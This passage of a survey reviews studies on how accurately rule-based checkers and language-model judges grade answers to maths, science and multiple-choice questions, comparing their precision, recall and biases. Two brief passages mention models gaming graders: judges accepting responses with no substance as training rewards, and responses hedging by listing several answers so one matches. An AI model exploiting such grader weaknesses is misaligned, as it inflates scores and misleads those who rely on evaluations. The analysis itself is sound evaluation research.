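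| Plausible working | 56 | A sound method that ends with 7 × 8 = 54 | Gives credit for the method | Precision |

Rounding errors can go either way, since whether 3.14 can stand for π depends on the question.

False acceptances lower only precision, while false rejections lower both recall and precision. The judge in the first worked example accepts 475 of 500 correct answers and 100 of 500 wrong ones, so its precision is 0.826 and its recall is 0.95. If it wrongly accepted 50 more answers, precision would fall to 0.76 and recall would not change. If it instead wrongly rejected 50 more, recall would fall to 0.85 and precision would slip to 0.81, because a smaller share of the accepted answers would be correct.

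### Rule-based checkers and model judges on the same answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules and models as judges of answers to mathematics problems from four collections that developers use for reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 questions from each collection and collected 8,000 responses from four models of different strengths. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, including 200 from a science collection. Measured against the human labels, GPT-4o's labels had an F1 of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.93.

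The next table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models. The last column gives results for the science collection, WebInstruct-Verified.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
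| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 98% for every checker on every collection, so when a fixed rule finds that two answers match, they almost always do. Nearly all the errors are therefore false rejections. VERL makes the most because it mainly compares strings, while the other two also parse LaTeX. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues give an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, but that figure fits only VERL. The other two average 92% and 93% on the mathematics collections.

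The answers that the rules missed included one from the first table, the polynomial form of C(n, 4), which counts the points where a polygon's diagonals cross. Another gave an angle as 45° when the key had π/4.

Huang and colleagues then tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters as judges, both alone and as a second check on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. These are the results on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematics collections for the rules:

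| Judge | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision after Math-Verify | Recall after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 0.988 | 0.877 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.979 | 0.880 | 0.971 | 0.904 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.948 | 0.721 | 0.954 | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.967 | 0.882 | 0.976 | 0.919 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.989 | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| general-verifier | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

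Used alone, the three general models were no better than the rules. The two 7B models had almost the same recall as Math-Verify and slightly lower precision, and the 1.5B model rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small reasoning models overthinking simple cases. xVerify and general-verifier, two models trained to check answers, were clearly better than the rules.

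Training may explain only part of the gap between the trained judges and the general models. The trained judges also received the original question, while the general models received only the two answers. The question often determines whether a difference in units or rounding matters.

The labels also limit how finely this test can rank judges. GPT-4o's F1 against human judgments was 0.97 on Skywork-OR1, so a few percent of the labels could be wrong, while the best judges differ in precision by only about one point.

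Huang and colleagues also found that model judges can accept responses with no substance, so a high score on labelled answers does not make a judge safe to use as a training reward.

### Why stronger models get more false rejections

The rules rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on responses from the two long-reasoning models and was higher on those from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match.

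A checker's recall can depend on which model's answers it judges. Suppose 80% of questions have simple answers, such as whole numbers, and the checker always recognises correct ones. The other 20% have complicated answers, and it recognises correct ones 60% of the time. A weak model solves 80% of the simple questions and 10% of the complicated ones, while a strong model solves 95% and 80%. The same checker then has a recall of 0.99 on the weak model's answers and 0.93 on the strong model's. Recall measured on older models may therefore be too high for newer, stronger ones.

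Strong models may also write their answers in more varied forms, even on easy questions. Huang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Measuring recall only on questions that every model answered correctly could separate them.

### What a second check gains

In the hybrid design, rules run first and a model sees only what they reject. If r₁ is the recall of the rules, and r₂ is the share of their false rejections that the model puts right, then

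hybrid recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify has a recall of 0.877, and general-verifier accepts 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify misses. The formula gives a recall of 0.98 for the hybrid, close to the measured 0.976. The hybrid's recall can't fall below that of the rules, so even the weak 1.5B model is useful here. That model recognises only 72% of correct answers alone, but the hybrid that uses it recognises 90%.

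The hybrid accepts more wrong answers than the rules alone, because the model adds its own false acceptances to those of the rules. With the 1.5B model, precision on Skywork-OR1 falls from 0.988 for the rules to 0.954 for the hybrid, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 4.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the hybrid as gaining about 3 points of recall while keeping precision above 98%. For the 1.5B model, that is about right as an average over the four collections, but not on the hardest one.

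The model's task is also harder than its overall scores suggest. Only about 10% to 25% of the answers that Math-Verify rejects are correct, judging by a random guesser's scores on them. With so few correct answers, a few false acceptances greatly lower precision. On these rejected answers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.59, while general-verifier had 0.90 and 0.86.

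The extra recall also helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR twice, once with rewards from Math-Verify alone and once with rewards from Math-Verify followed by the 1.5B model. The best version from the first run averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the best from the second averaged 57.3%. The second run took about a quarter longer.

### Strict and lenient judges

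When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they nearly always reject correct answers, but language models vary in whether they tend to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three models by hand while choosing a judge for their experiments in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

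| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. Gemma was too lenient about them and GPT-4o was too strict. The grading prompt for mathematics listed "10", "10.00" and "$10" as equivalent but gave no general rule for units, so each model had to use its own.

It is unclear whether the rates are shares of all 100 verdicts or of the wrong and right answers separately. If they are shares of all verdicts, Gemma would raise a model's measured accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o would lower it by 10. The sample is small, but the two judges clearly err in opposite directions. Gemma's leniency was specific to numbers, as its false positive rate was 4% on 100 verdicts about HotPotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

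GPT-4o's strictness matters beyond this test because other researchers use the model as a reference judge. The human check in *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that strictness was a small problem in that study, but the study used a different prompt, which included the question and an instruction to explain the comparison step by step.

Narrowing the judge's task can prevent most such differences. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark that turns olympiad proofs about inequalities into questions with short answers. In one type, the model must find the best constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b, which is 2. In the other, it must choose from six options for the sign between two expressions.

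The final-answer judge is GPT-4o mini, a small model. It extracts the constant or option letter from the response's closing sentence, then checks whether a constant equals the reference value. The prompt has explicit rules for awkward cases. For example, 3/2 matches 1.5, but 6.28318530718 does not match 2π because the problems ask for exact values. On 80 human-labelled solutions, the judge made no mistakes, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 1.00.

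With 80 cases, a true error rate of up to about 4% is still plausible. The answers are also easier to compare than many in mathematics, since half of the development problems have an option letter as the answer. One of the prompt's rules would cause false rejections on other problems. Under this rule, the judge must reject an answer if showing the equivalence takes several non-obvious steps, so it would reject GPT-5's correct formula for the Chinese team selection problem.

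Sheng and colleagues also tried a single judge that assessed the whole solution at once, and it agreed poorly with people on the same 80 examples. The comparison is not like for like, however, because this holistic judge had to assess the reasoning as well as the final answer. The fairer comparison is with the full system, which adds four judges that each look for one kind of flaw in the reasoning:

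| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conclusions drawn from a few special cases | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Gaps in the logic | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Improper rounding | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic mistakes | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The positive class here appears to be solutions without the flaw. If so, the arithmetic judge caught only about 30% of the solutions with a calculation error, even though it runs calculations as Python code. In one failure that Sheng and colleagues describe, it checked a correct line but never extracted the one with the error.

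Sheng and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.93, the average of the five judges' scores. However, a solution passes only if all five judges pass it. If the judges' errors were independent, about 91% of fully sound solutions would pass. The results are stronger evidence for using a separate judge for final answers than for the whole system.

### Problem difficulty

Older research linked judges' accuracy to the difficulty of the problem. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave a judge two solutions to the same problem and no reference answer. The judge had to decide whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. Eight open models served as judges, and each saw every pair of solutions in both orders. These are the results for the two best judges and the weakest one on school problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra (AQUA-RAT)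 and competition problems (MATH):

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all pairs | 90.1% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, all pairs | 89.2% | 72.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all pairs | 64.3% | 61.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one solution correct | 78.2% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, one solution correct | 76.9% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, one solution correct | 27.8% | 24.1% | 22.6% |

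Across all pairs of solutions, all eight judges did worse on MATH than on GSM8K, and Stephan and colleagues conclude that difficult problems are difficult to judge. But when exactly one solution was correct, five of the eight judges did better on MATH. Much of the overall drop probably comes from the mix of pairs, because hard problems produce more pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The four best judges found those pairs hardest, but they recognised pairs of correct solutions more than 95% of the time. A judge inclined to accept answers therefore does worse on hard problems even if its error rate on each kind of pair stays the same.

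The study also has evidence that judges accept wrong answers when the working is convincing. When one solution was correct and the other wrong, judges usually favoured the one from the model that was better at the task overall. If the weaker model had the correct solution, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues, who could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from stylistic features alone, suggest that better models write more persuasively.

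Another explanation is that the judge, often a strong model itself, makes the same mistake as the stronger solver. Either way, giving the judge a reference answer should help a lot.

### Learning rules from a judge's mistakes

AutoVerifier, which Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, combines rules and a model differently from the hybrid in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Its rules can reject an answer as well as accept it, and AI agents write them by studying the judge's past errors. The method has five steps:

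1. GPT-5.4-Mini judges 5,000 labelled examples, and the system collects the verdicts that contradict the labels.
2. The system groups these errors by type of answer and type of mistake. For each recurring pattern, GPT-5.5 writes a "rule card", which records when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, when to abstain, and examples for and against.
3. If ordinary code can make the comparison, GPT-5.5 writes a module that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". If the comparison needs judgment, the lesson goes into GPT-5.4-Mini's prompt instead.
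4. The system runs each new module on the examples again. It keeps the module only if it covers new cases and contradicts none of the labels.
5. After ten rounds, the researchers freeze everything. On a new response the modules run first in a fixed order, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides only if they all abstain.

The genotype error in the first table is one that a rule card can fix. A question about corn had the reference answer AaCCRr, and the response gave AaCCrr. Converting both to lower case, a common step in tidying text, makes them identical, but capital letters carry meaning in genetics. The system found similar pairs, such as the alloy codes ZCuPb30 and ZPbSn10Cu5, and wrote a module that preserves capitals in such identifiers. The module rejects an answer only if it finds a complete identifier in both the reference and the response, and it abstains if the reference identifier appears anywhere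 in the response.

Zhao and colleagues tested the frozen system on four sets totalling 8,295 labelled answers. Yan and colleagues created VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, SCI-VerifyBench covers science, and VerifierBench comes from the CompassVerifier paper. Among the earlier judges compared, SCI-Verifier specialises in scientific answers, and CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B can run calculations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

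| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 50.55 | 70.76 | 46.68 | 61.52 |
| Math-Verify | 66.95 | 76.00 | 60.32 | 59.92 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95 | 83.10 | 80.16 | 80.80 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 90.80 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.30 | 86.28 | 93.01 |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60 | 91.90 | 89.70 | – |
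| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.30 | 90.29 | 86.76 | 90.77 |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75 | 92.43 | 89.92 | 93.11 |

AutoVerifier has the highest score on all four sets, but Zhao and colleagues are too generous in calling its lead a "large margin". It beats the best earlier judge on each set by between 0.10 and 0.53 points, and that judge's score always lies within AutoVerifier's 95% confidence interval. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, does about as well on the three sets for which it has a score. The table gives only accuracy, so it does not show whether any of these judges makes more false acceptances than false rejections, or the reverse.

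The evidence that the modules help is stronger. With the same model and prompt, adding them raised accuracy on every set. The gains ranged from 0.55 points on VerifyBench to 3.12 on SCI-VerifyBench, and none of the four confidence intervals included zero. The modules also raised the average score of a different model, Qwen3-4B, from 89.3% to 91.6%.

The modules decided 2,665 cases, accepting 1,676 answers and rejecting 989, and every decision matched the label. In 149 of those cases, GPT-5.4-Mini alone had given the wrong verdict. The corrections show where a capable judge still slips:

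| Type of module | Verdicts corrected |
|---|---|
| Invalid or conflicting outputs | 38 |
| Unusual formats and boundary cases | 24 |
| Numbers and units | 22 |
| Fixed options, such as yes or no | 20 |
| Symbolic mathematics and intervals | 19 |
| Extraction of the final answer | 15 |
| Text and sequences | 11 |

These counts include only errors that code can fix, so they understate mistakes that need judgment. The perfect record also depends on the strict test in step 4. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a few generic rules, such as exact matching of final answers, the rules decided 502 cases and overturned 15 of the model's correct verdicts. Overall accuracy fell from 91.15% to 91.02%.

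Some of the examples the modules are based on overlap with the test sets. An automated check found 84 near-matches when it compared questions together with their reference answers, but none when it also compared the responses.

Judges may be close to the limit of what these test sets can measure. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements between AutoVerifier and the labels, 20 from each set. They blamed 27 on the judge and 53 on doubtful labels, ambiguous reference answers or questions with several valid answers. They had built the system and could see its verdicts, so they may have judged it too leniently. But even if the test sets cause only half of the disagreements, that half is still several times larger than the gap between AutoVerifier and the best earlier judges, which is half a point or less.

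## Errors in judging multiple-choice answers

The reference answer to a multiple-choice question is usually a single letter, but responses rarely are, so the grader has to work out which option the response chose. It also needs the list of options to know what the letter refers to. Many responses explain the choice, and the explanation can contradict it.

### Hard cases

Take the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options A) Venus, B) Mercury, C) Mars and D) Earth. The key is B. The table applies four simple grading rules to some awkward responses:

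- The first-letter and last-letter rules compare the first or last option letter in the response with the first or last in the key.
- Strict matching requires the response to commit to exactly the letters in the key.
- Content matching ignores letters and compares the text of the chosen option with the text of the correct one.

| Response | First letter | Last letter | Strict matching | Content matching |
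|---|---|---|---|---|
| "C, Mercury" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| "Either A or B" | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "Mercury" | No letter found | No letter found | Incorrect | Correct |
| "A small planet, Mercury" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| "A", when the question asks for both planets without moons (key: A and B) | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

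The right verdict on "C, Mercury", which gives the wrong letter but the right planet, depends on the purpose of the test. It is wrong on an exam that grades the letter, but right for someone who only wants to know the planet. The other rows show clear judging errors. In "A small planet, Mercury", the letter rules treat the article "A" as option A. When a question has several correct options, a rule that reads only one letter can pass an incomplete answer.

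Content matching works only if the judge's input includes the text of the correct option. A judge that receives the question without its options, the key "B" and the response "Mercury" has to guess what option B was or solve the question itself. Writing the key as "B) Mercury" avoids this.

How often a response lacks a clear letter depends mostly on the prompt and the model. Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *MEENA (PersianMMMU)*, tested models on school exam questions with images. They could not extract a chosen option from about half of the responses using text patterns, so they had GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, infer the choice. Some of these responses chose no option and said, for example, that the image was missing.

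Counting unreadable answers as wrong can make a score much too low. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, by Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), tests what models know about the languages in which children learn to read. It matches multiple-choice answers against text patterns and sends any that don't match to Claude Sonnet 5. On the English questions, 103 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 137 answers matched a pattern, and 95 of those were right. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the other 34 and found them all right, for a final score of 94.2%. Counting those 34 as wrong would have given a score of 69.3%.

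Excluding unreadable answers can also distort a score. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 15 of the 40 recovered answers were right, so excluding all 40 would have raised its score from 48.9% to 53.6%.

### SLMJury

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, *SLMJury*, with 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B (which was also one of the judges), each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks, which gave each judge 64,824 responses to grade in each configuration. Three of the benchmarks are mathematical and five are multiple-choice:

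- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.
- WinoGrande asks which of two things an ambiguous word refers to.
- TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions.

The judges saw the question with its options, the reference answer and the response. A rule-based checker supplied the true verdicts. In one test, judges gave a one-word verdict within 10 tokens. In the other, they reasoned first, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Three models that always reason took only the second test. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the judges, with the 10-token test first.

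| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 98.5 / 97.5 | 92.1 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 88.0 | 79.5 / 79.2 | 93.9 / 92.7 | 89.6 / 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.9 / 96.5 | 94.1 / 93.5 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 79.4 / 79.7 | 93.2 / 94.7 | 89.5 / 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3 / 97.9 | 93.8 / 92.7 | 83.1 / 87.8 | 76.6 / 79.4 | 71.4 / 94.6 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 / 96.8 | 91.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 85.8 | 76.0 / 73.8 | 91.6 / 75.5 | 86.8 / 83.7 |
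| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.5 / 98.0 | 93.1 / 90.9 | 60.8 / 85.9 | 55.4 / 75.7 | 64.4 / 85.4 | 77.5 / 86.6 |

Laddha and colleagues report that the top judges score 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag supplies 31% of the questions, so it strongly affects the overall result. It accounts for about 61% of Phi-4's errors at the short budget.

Qwen3-4B scored 23 points lower on WinoGrande with the short budget. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the several steps it takes to work out what a word refers to. But the judge has the answer key, so it doesn't need to work this out. It may need the extra steps to match a name in the response to a letter in the key. More reasoning doesn't always help, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 points lower on WinoGrande when it reasoned first.

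For the three best judges at the short budget, 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances. Lenient instructions made this worse for some judges. When the prompt described a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, but the accuracy of Qwen3-14B stayed within 0.08 points across six such personas. A strict persona caused the largest drop, lowering the accuracy of Phi-4-mini with the long budget from 87.6% to 75.7%.

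Combining judges helped little. The best of ten three-judge juries reached 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that debated their verdicts reached 87.0%, slightly below the 87.8% for one copy that reasoned alone. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, a copy that had been right accepted wrong arguments from the others.

### Errors in the SLMJury checker

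The jury result is a reason to suspect that the checker mislabeled some responses. If three judges with these error rates erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The actual figure was 89.61%, so the judges nearly always disagree with the checker on the same responses. Laddha and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges share their mistakes, but wrong labels from the checker would produce the same pattern.

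The judges' scores also level off at almost the same point on each benchmark. With the long budget, six judges from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag. The same six scored about 88% on both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, although the ARC-Challenge questions are harder. Faulty labels are a simpler explanation for these limits than judging errors, because judges that handle 96% to 98% of GSM8K answers correctly are unlikely to misread one science answer in eight when they only have to compare it with a letter.

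The checker can fail in several ways. It first looks for a letter in a box or a phrase such as "the answer is B". If that fails, it tries looser rules, and finally accepts any stray letter from A to D or converts a digit from 1 to 4 into a letter. The paper describes it in one place as scanning from the end of the response and in another as taking the first letter, and these methods can give different results when a response discusses several options. The prompt for HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA asked only for "the best option", so a model could reasonably reply with the text of an option and no letter.

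Laddha and colleagues report that the checker extracted an answer from at least 98% of the responses on every multiple-choice set. This rate does not measure how often the extracted letter matched the response's final answer.

Such mistakes by the checker would mostly look like false acceptances by the judge. If the checker picked one of four letters at random, it would label a correct response "incorrect" three times in four, but a wrong response "correct" only one time in four. The excess of false acceptances is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with lenient judges.

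Wrong labels could explain the whole gap between Phi-4's scores on mathematics and HellaSwag only if about one HellaSwag label in six were wrong, which would be a high rate even for a checker with such loose rules. If wrong labels caused half of Phi-4's HellaSwag errors, its accuracy there would be about 90% and its overall accuracy would be 92.7%. The other errors could come from faults that the judges share, or from the reference answers, which were full worked solutions for mathematics but only letters for multiple choice.

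Checker errors can't explain the differences between judges, because all the judges were scored against the same labels. Qwen2.5-7B's 61% on ARC-Easy at the short budget reflects a real weakness in that judge. Having people read 100 of the HellaSwag responses on which Phi-4 and the checker disagree would show, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of those disagreements comes from checker errors.

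### Two judges checked by people

Human labels show that the judge can also be at fault. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied how well ten open models can tell whether their own answers are right when the question, answer and instructions are in different languages. One of their question sets was MMMLU, a professional translation of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They prompted the models to give the option letter first and then a brief explanation.

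The five researchers first used M-Prometheus-14B, an open multilingual judge, to rate each response from 1 to 5, and counted responses rated 4 or 5 as correct. They then graded a sample themselves without seeing the ratings. The table's precision and recall figures, and its specificity figure for exact matching, are calculated from the published rates for 306 MMMLU responses.

| Grader | Share accepted | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
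|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 37.9% | – | – | – | – |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 66.0% | 69.3% | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Exact option match | 51.6% | 85.6% | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The judge accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Exact matching also looks lenient, but mainly because the reviewers failed responses that chose the right option and justified it wrongly. Exact matching agreed with the reviewers 98.1% of the time on the choice of option alone. The judge accepted 55 responses that chose the wrong option, more than a third of all such responses in the sample, so a looser standard for justifications doesn't fully explain its leniency.

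Yeom and colleagues therefore scored MMMLU by exact matching, which changed one of their main results. Models scored 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones under exact matching, but only 3.8 points higher under the judge, so the judge must have inflated the Hindi scores by 16 points more than the English ones.

Exact matching worked well because the prompt put the letter first. The rules failed to extract an option from only 1.5% of the 345,600 MMMLU responses, and these counted as wrong. The 98.1% may be slightly too high, since the researchers settled the extraction rules after they had finished the human ratings. Exact matching also can't detect defective questions. The reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 MMMLU items they audited, and in 23 of these the options no longer matched the originals.

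On the two sets with free-text answers, the same judge was too strict, accepting 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points fewer responses than people did. A developer who had validated it only on free text would have expected it to understate the MMMLU scores.

A model-based scorer gave better results on *KMMMU*, a set of 3,466 Korean exam questions with images. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each response, and Gemini-2.5-Flash decides whether it matches the key. Three people graded 600 responses, 100 from each of six models. Across models, their agreement with the scorer ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, and their agreement with each other from 0.91 to 0.99. The scorer tended to do worse on the models whose responses people also found harder to grade.

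The scorer's task was narrower than M-Prometheus's, because it compared a short extracted answer with the key instead of rating a whole response on a five-point scale. That probably helped, but Gemini is also a stronger model, and the two studies don't show how much of the difference came from the task and how much from the model. The KMMMU sample also mixes multiple-choice and open questions. If half of each model's sample was multiple-choice, agreement on those questions could have been as low as 0.76 for the worst model, still above M-Prometheus's 0.69. The agreement figures don't show whether the scorer's errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections.

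### Removing the options

Another solution is to avoid option letters. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the model only the question and let it answer in its own words. A second model then compares the response with the text of the correct option.

Their main reason is that the options reveal too much about the answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It succeeded 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would succeed 10% of the time, and 87% on HellaSwag. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly. The correct answer is 0, and it is the only option without a unit. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone.

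On the hardest problems in MATH, they compared several ways of evaluating Qwen2.5-7B with the verdicts of Math-Verify on its free-form answers. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which corrects for chance:

| Evaluation method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a key | 0.72 |
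| The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A very small model given the answer key judged answers far better than a very large model without it. In most mismatches on ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer unaided, so the low figure there does not imply misread letters.

Two of the researchers graded four models' responses by hand, 800 for MMLU-Pro and 792 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They accepted numerical answers with a relative error of up to 1%. Qwen3-4B agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with them just as well. Judges without the answer key did worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct.

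These results cover only questions that suit the method, and many multiple-choice questions don't, because they make no sense without the options or have several good answers. For MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues first had DeepSeek-V3 remove questions that depend on the options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. They then sampled 800 of those, and both annotators agreed that 493 were specific enough and had only one correct answer. Very roughly, then, a little over a quarter of the benchmark would pass both steps. GPQA Diamond shrank from 198 questions to 126. In MMLU-Pro, law, psychology and history lost many of their questions, so the filtered set measures a different mix of knowledge. HellaSwag would suit the method especially poorly, because a short text can continue in many plausible ways.

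A model could also hedge by giving a vague answer or by listing several so that one might match. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well their judges reject such answers. Their guidelines let annotators accept a response that differed in detail from the key if it included everything in the key. Read literally, that rule would also accept a response that names the right answer alongside a wrong one.

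## When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the reference answer

In tests by Chandak and colleagues, a very small model with the answer key judged answers better than a very large one without it. How much a key helps depends on the answer the judge would have given on its own. A judge without a key may be unable to solve the question, and one with a correct key may still favor a different answer. If the key is wrong, a judge that would have answered correctly can look worse than one that wouldn't have.

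### Judging without a key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older set, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers could split each judge's verdicts by whether its own answer to the question was right. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

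| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no key | Same questions, human-written key | Questions it got wrong, no key | Same questions, human-written key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges graded little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Giving GPT-4o the reference answer raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses, so although these questions are probably harder to grade as well as to answer, that difficulty can't be the main reason for the poor grading.

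A weak judge with a reference answer can also outperform a stronger judge without one. Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference answer has a higher kappa than GPT-4o without one in both halves of the table. The two judges got different questions wrong, so F1 over all the responses is a cleaner comparison. Yi 1.5 34B answered only 36% of the finance questions correctly, but its F1 was 0.83 with the reference answer, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o without it.

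The key can come from a model, as long as someone has checked it. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written keys, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 when given no key. For a developer with a limited budget, checking the keys is therefore probably a better use of money than a more expensive judge.

A current model has the same weakness as the older models in that study. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen models as judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They computed the reference answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered every question under six set-ups, which ranged from memory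 alone to searching papers and querying the database. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were correct. The judges graded each answer under three conditions: with the reference answer, with the passages and database queries behind the answer, and with neither. Precision in the table is calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
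|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.66 |
| | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.33 |
| | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.58 |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.36 |
| | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.25 |

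Without the key or the retrieved material, the two Qwen judges had a precision of about 0.25, compared with 0.20 for accepting every answer. Opus did much better, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

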